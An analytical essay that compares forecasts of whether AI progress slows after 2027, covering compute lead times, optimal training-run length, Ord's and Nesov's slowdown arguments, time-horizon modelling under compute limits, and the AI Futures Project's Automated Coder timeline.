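Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than chip production for a while, as they take a larger share. If their combined compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share rises 1.6-fold each year, going from 25% to 100% in about three years. Other buyers will outbid them long before that, so their growth would have to slow towards that of the world supply before the end of 2028. At that rate, each order of magnitude would take 2.5 years.

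Supply could tighten. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may replace data centres and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. The memory maker Micron had already contracted more than three-quarters of its deliveries for financial year 2027.

Larger projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long investments of different sizes take from planning to use. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one or two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two or three. Investments of around $300 billion need new chip factories, which take four or five years. The lead time grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute.

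Longer lead times also delay investment decisions. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times more money at once. They fund one step, wait to see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times mean a longer wait before each decision. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was growing it 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accounting for the growing lead times, Epoch AI forecast that cluster for about 2035.

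So far companies have moved faster than this forecast implied. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, the low end of its earlier estimate, and OpenAI's compute spending has since grown threefold a year. But the longest lead times, for new chip factories, affect only the largest investments, and no one has invested that much yet. The November cut by SemiAnalysis also fits the argument about investors, who became more cautious after one quarter of slower revenue growth. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after spending slowed, because companies could use a larger share of their compute for training.

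### How long a run can usefully last

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still train a larger model by running the job longer. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018. Each year, clusters had 1.7 times as many chips, the chips were 1.4 times as fast, and runs were 1.5 times as long, so compute grew about 3.6-fold. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 2.7 years instead of 1.8.

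Runs can't lengthen forever, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to fix its equipment and algorithms when the run begins. If the effective compute available from a day of training improves at a continuous rate r per year, a run of L years ending on that date provides an amount proportional to

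L · e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, r is the natural logarithm of 4.2, or 1.44, and the best length is 0.7 years, a little over eight months. If the company's budget also triples each year, the best length is less than five months, because next year's cluster will be much larger. Three-month runs that lengthen 1.5-fold a year would reach eight months in two and a half years.

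Real training runs are more flexible than the calculation assumes. OpenAI changed parts of its training method during the GPT-4.5 run, and a company can add chips to a job that has already started. The optimal run length also increases when progress slows, reaching 16 months with a constant budget and algorithms that improve only 1.5-fold a year. Longer runs would therefore make up for part of a slowdown, though a company could move from eight months to 16 only once.

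### Ord's slowing from 2027

The earliest dated forecast is Toby Ord's. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted only a small slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", because reinforcement learning (RL) grew from a very small base. He thought companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it equalled pretraining, and roughly tenfold again after that, since they had already shown with GPT-4.5 that they could afford a run of that size. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues that further increases will soon be impractical.

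Ord says nobody knows whether researchers will find another method to scale, and he doesn't assume they will. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that the field has already found one twice. It adds that even without another, threefold improvements in algorithms and 1.4-fold improvements in hardware each year would increase effective compute by an order of magnitude every 1.6 years. This estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast when companies have less new compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

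The 2026 results don't settle the matter, since Ord expected most of the slowdown later. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, no slower than before. How much further RL could grow at the time of Ord's forecast is also still disputed. If RL had already overtaken pretraining in 2025, as Sutskever said, the first of Ord's two tenfold increases was complete before he made the forecast.

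### Nesov's slowing after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, bases the forecast in his 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* on the cost of training systems. He compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The Abilene cluster would have about 160 times the computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a frontier training system was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

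Once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that training compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase will take until 2050. He also expects natural text to run out at about the time this slowdown begins, which would make the later growth less useful for pretraining.

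In his figures for model size, he assumes that a cluster of any size uses 40% of its chips' capacity for three and a half months. The figures therefore hold only if engineers solve the problems of each new cluster size in time for the run. He makes no such assumption about RL, which he thought in 2025 might mostly bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining.

Readers of the post disputed the size and timing of the slowdown more than its direction. One estimated that chip production would keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware would improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold instead of 1.4-fold, and argued that chipmakers would accept lower profits if demand weakened. Nesov replied that removing about 60% of a system's cost would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader expected capability to lag behind compute, because companies take time to learn how to use a much larger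 cluster and they keep improving their algorithms. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what a compute slowdown would do to the length of task that AI can finish. The time horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

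growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant they estimate from the past. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves it on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

They tested the first part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families and benchmarks, and for 95% after they adjusted for smaller models having trained on more text than was optimal. The largest models fell slightly below the line. Most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, because few of the models had been run on METR's own tests.

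The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown moves the forecast date for a model that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the growth to one month falls in the slow period.

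Whitfill and colleagues thus assume that experimental compute sets the pace at which future problems get solved, and that faster or cheaper researchers would not raise it. They acknowledge that this rules out AI speeding up its own development, but METR's estimate that AI caused much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic already makes the assumption doubtful.

### AI Futures Project's acceleration

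AI Futures Project builds that feedback into its model and forecasts faster progress. It tries to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he expected it slightly earlier.

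The simplest version of the group's method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates a factor of 2 now and 20 at the milestone. He assumes the part of this factor above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the milestone at about May 2028.

The date of the milestone depends heavily on the starting speed-up. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought this was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. With the same doubling time, a starting value of 1.04 moves the milestone to spring 2030. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey would put it in the second half of 2027.

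The forecast assumes progress is "as fast as is technically feasible", so it leaves out pauses like those of 2026. It also assumes developers' data improves in step with their algorithms, which Lifland suspects is somewhat too optimistic. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowers the model's probability of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, because unknown problems are more likely to delay it than to bring it forward.

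| Forecast | Expected change | What sets the date | Assumption about future problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Ord) | Slower progress from 2027 | RL runs out of cheap early gains | Leaves open whether researchers find a new method to scale |
| *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov) | Slower compute growth by about 2029, slower progress later | Companies can't keep raising their spending | Engineers keep each larger cluster as efficient as the last |
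| Whitfill and colleagues | Slower growth in time horizons from about 2028 | OpenAI's 2025 spending plans | Engineers solve them in proportion to the growth of experimental compute |
| Epoch AI | Slower compute growth with each tenfold step | Investors wait longer for results | Covers construction and investment, not faults in training |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Faster progress, with Automated Coder in about 2028 | AI speeds up programming | Researchers solve them at the recent pace, then faster with AI's help |

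None of these forecasts separately accounts for training problems that take longer to solve at each new size. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised that possibility in an interview quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He sees "a clear possibility" that the field will hit an unforeseen problem it can't solve quickly, but he considers this unlikely and gives no date.

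### What to watch by 2028

Spending will provide the earliest evidence. If a company pays for a training system costing around $140 billion by 2028, compute growth will have matched Nesov's forecast up to the point where he expects it to flatten. If spending peaked in 2027, compute growth would slow sooner than he expected, and AI companies would have to get most further progress from better methods and cheaper chips. Whether three record-breaking sites open as planned between October 2027 and January 2028 is a more concrete test, because satellite images and building permits make large construction projects hard to hide.

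Capability scores in 2027 will test Ord's forecast if compute keeps growing. He would be right if the Capabilities Index rose clearly more slowly than its recent pace of about 16 points a year while companies spent ten times as much on RL. If the index kept rising because someone found a new method to scale, his forecast would have failed, though his account of RL could still be correct. Continued progress in 2028 would do little to test Nesov's forecast, because capability may lag compute by two or three years.

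Forecasters need a period of slower compute growth to test Whitfill's model against the AI Futures Project's. If growth in time horizons slows in proportion, compute was the main constraint. If time horizons keep doubling at the old rate for several years, algorithms or AI labour must be compensating for the slower growth in compute. A month or two of data would not be enough to tell, because new models come out irregularly and METR's tests may not contain enough long tasks to measure the best models.

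The most direct evidence on engineering problems would be how long it takes from when a cluster opens to when the first model that uses all of it is finished. If that time stays the same over two tenfold increases in scale, engineers are solving new problems as fast as they solved the old ones. If it grows by half a year or more each time, the problems are getting harder faster than companies can add people and AI to solve them. Companies rarely publish both dates, and they would also have to say how many weeks they paused for safety reasons, because outsiders can't tell a deliberate pause from a run that won't converge.
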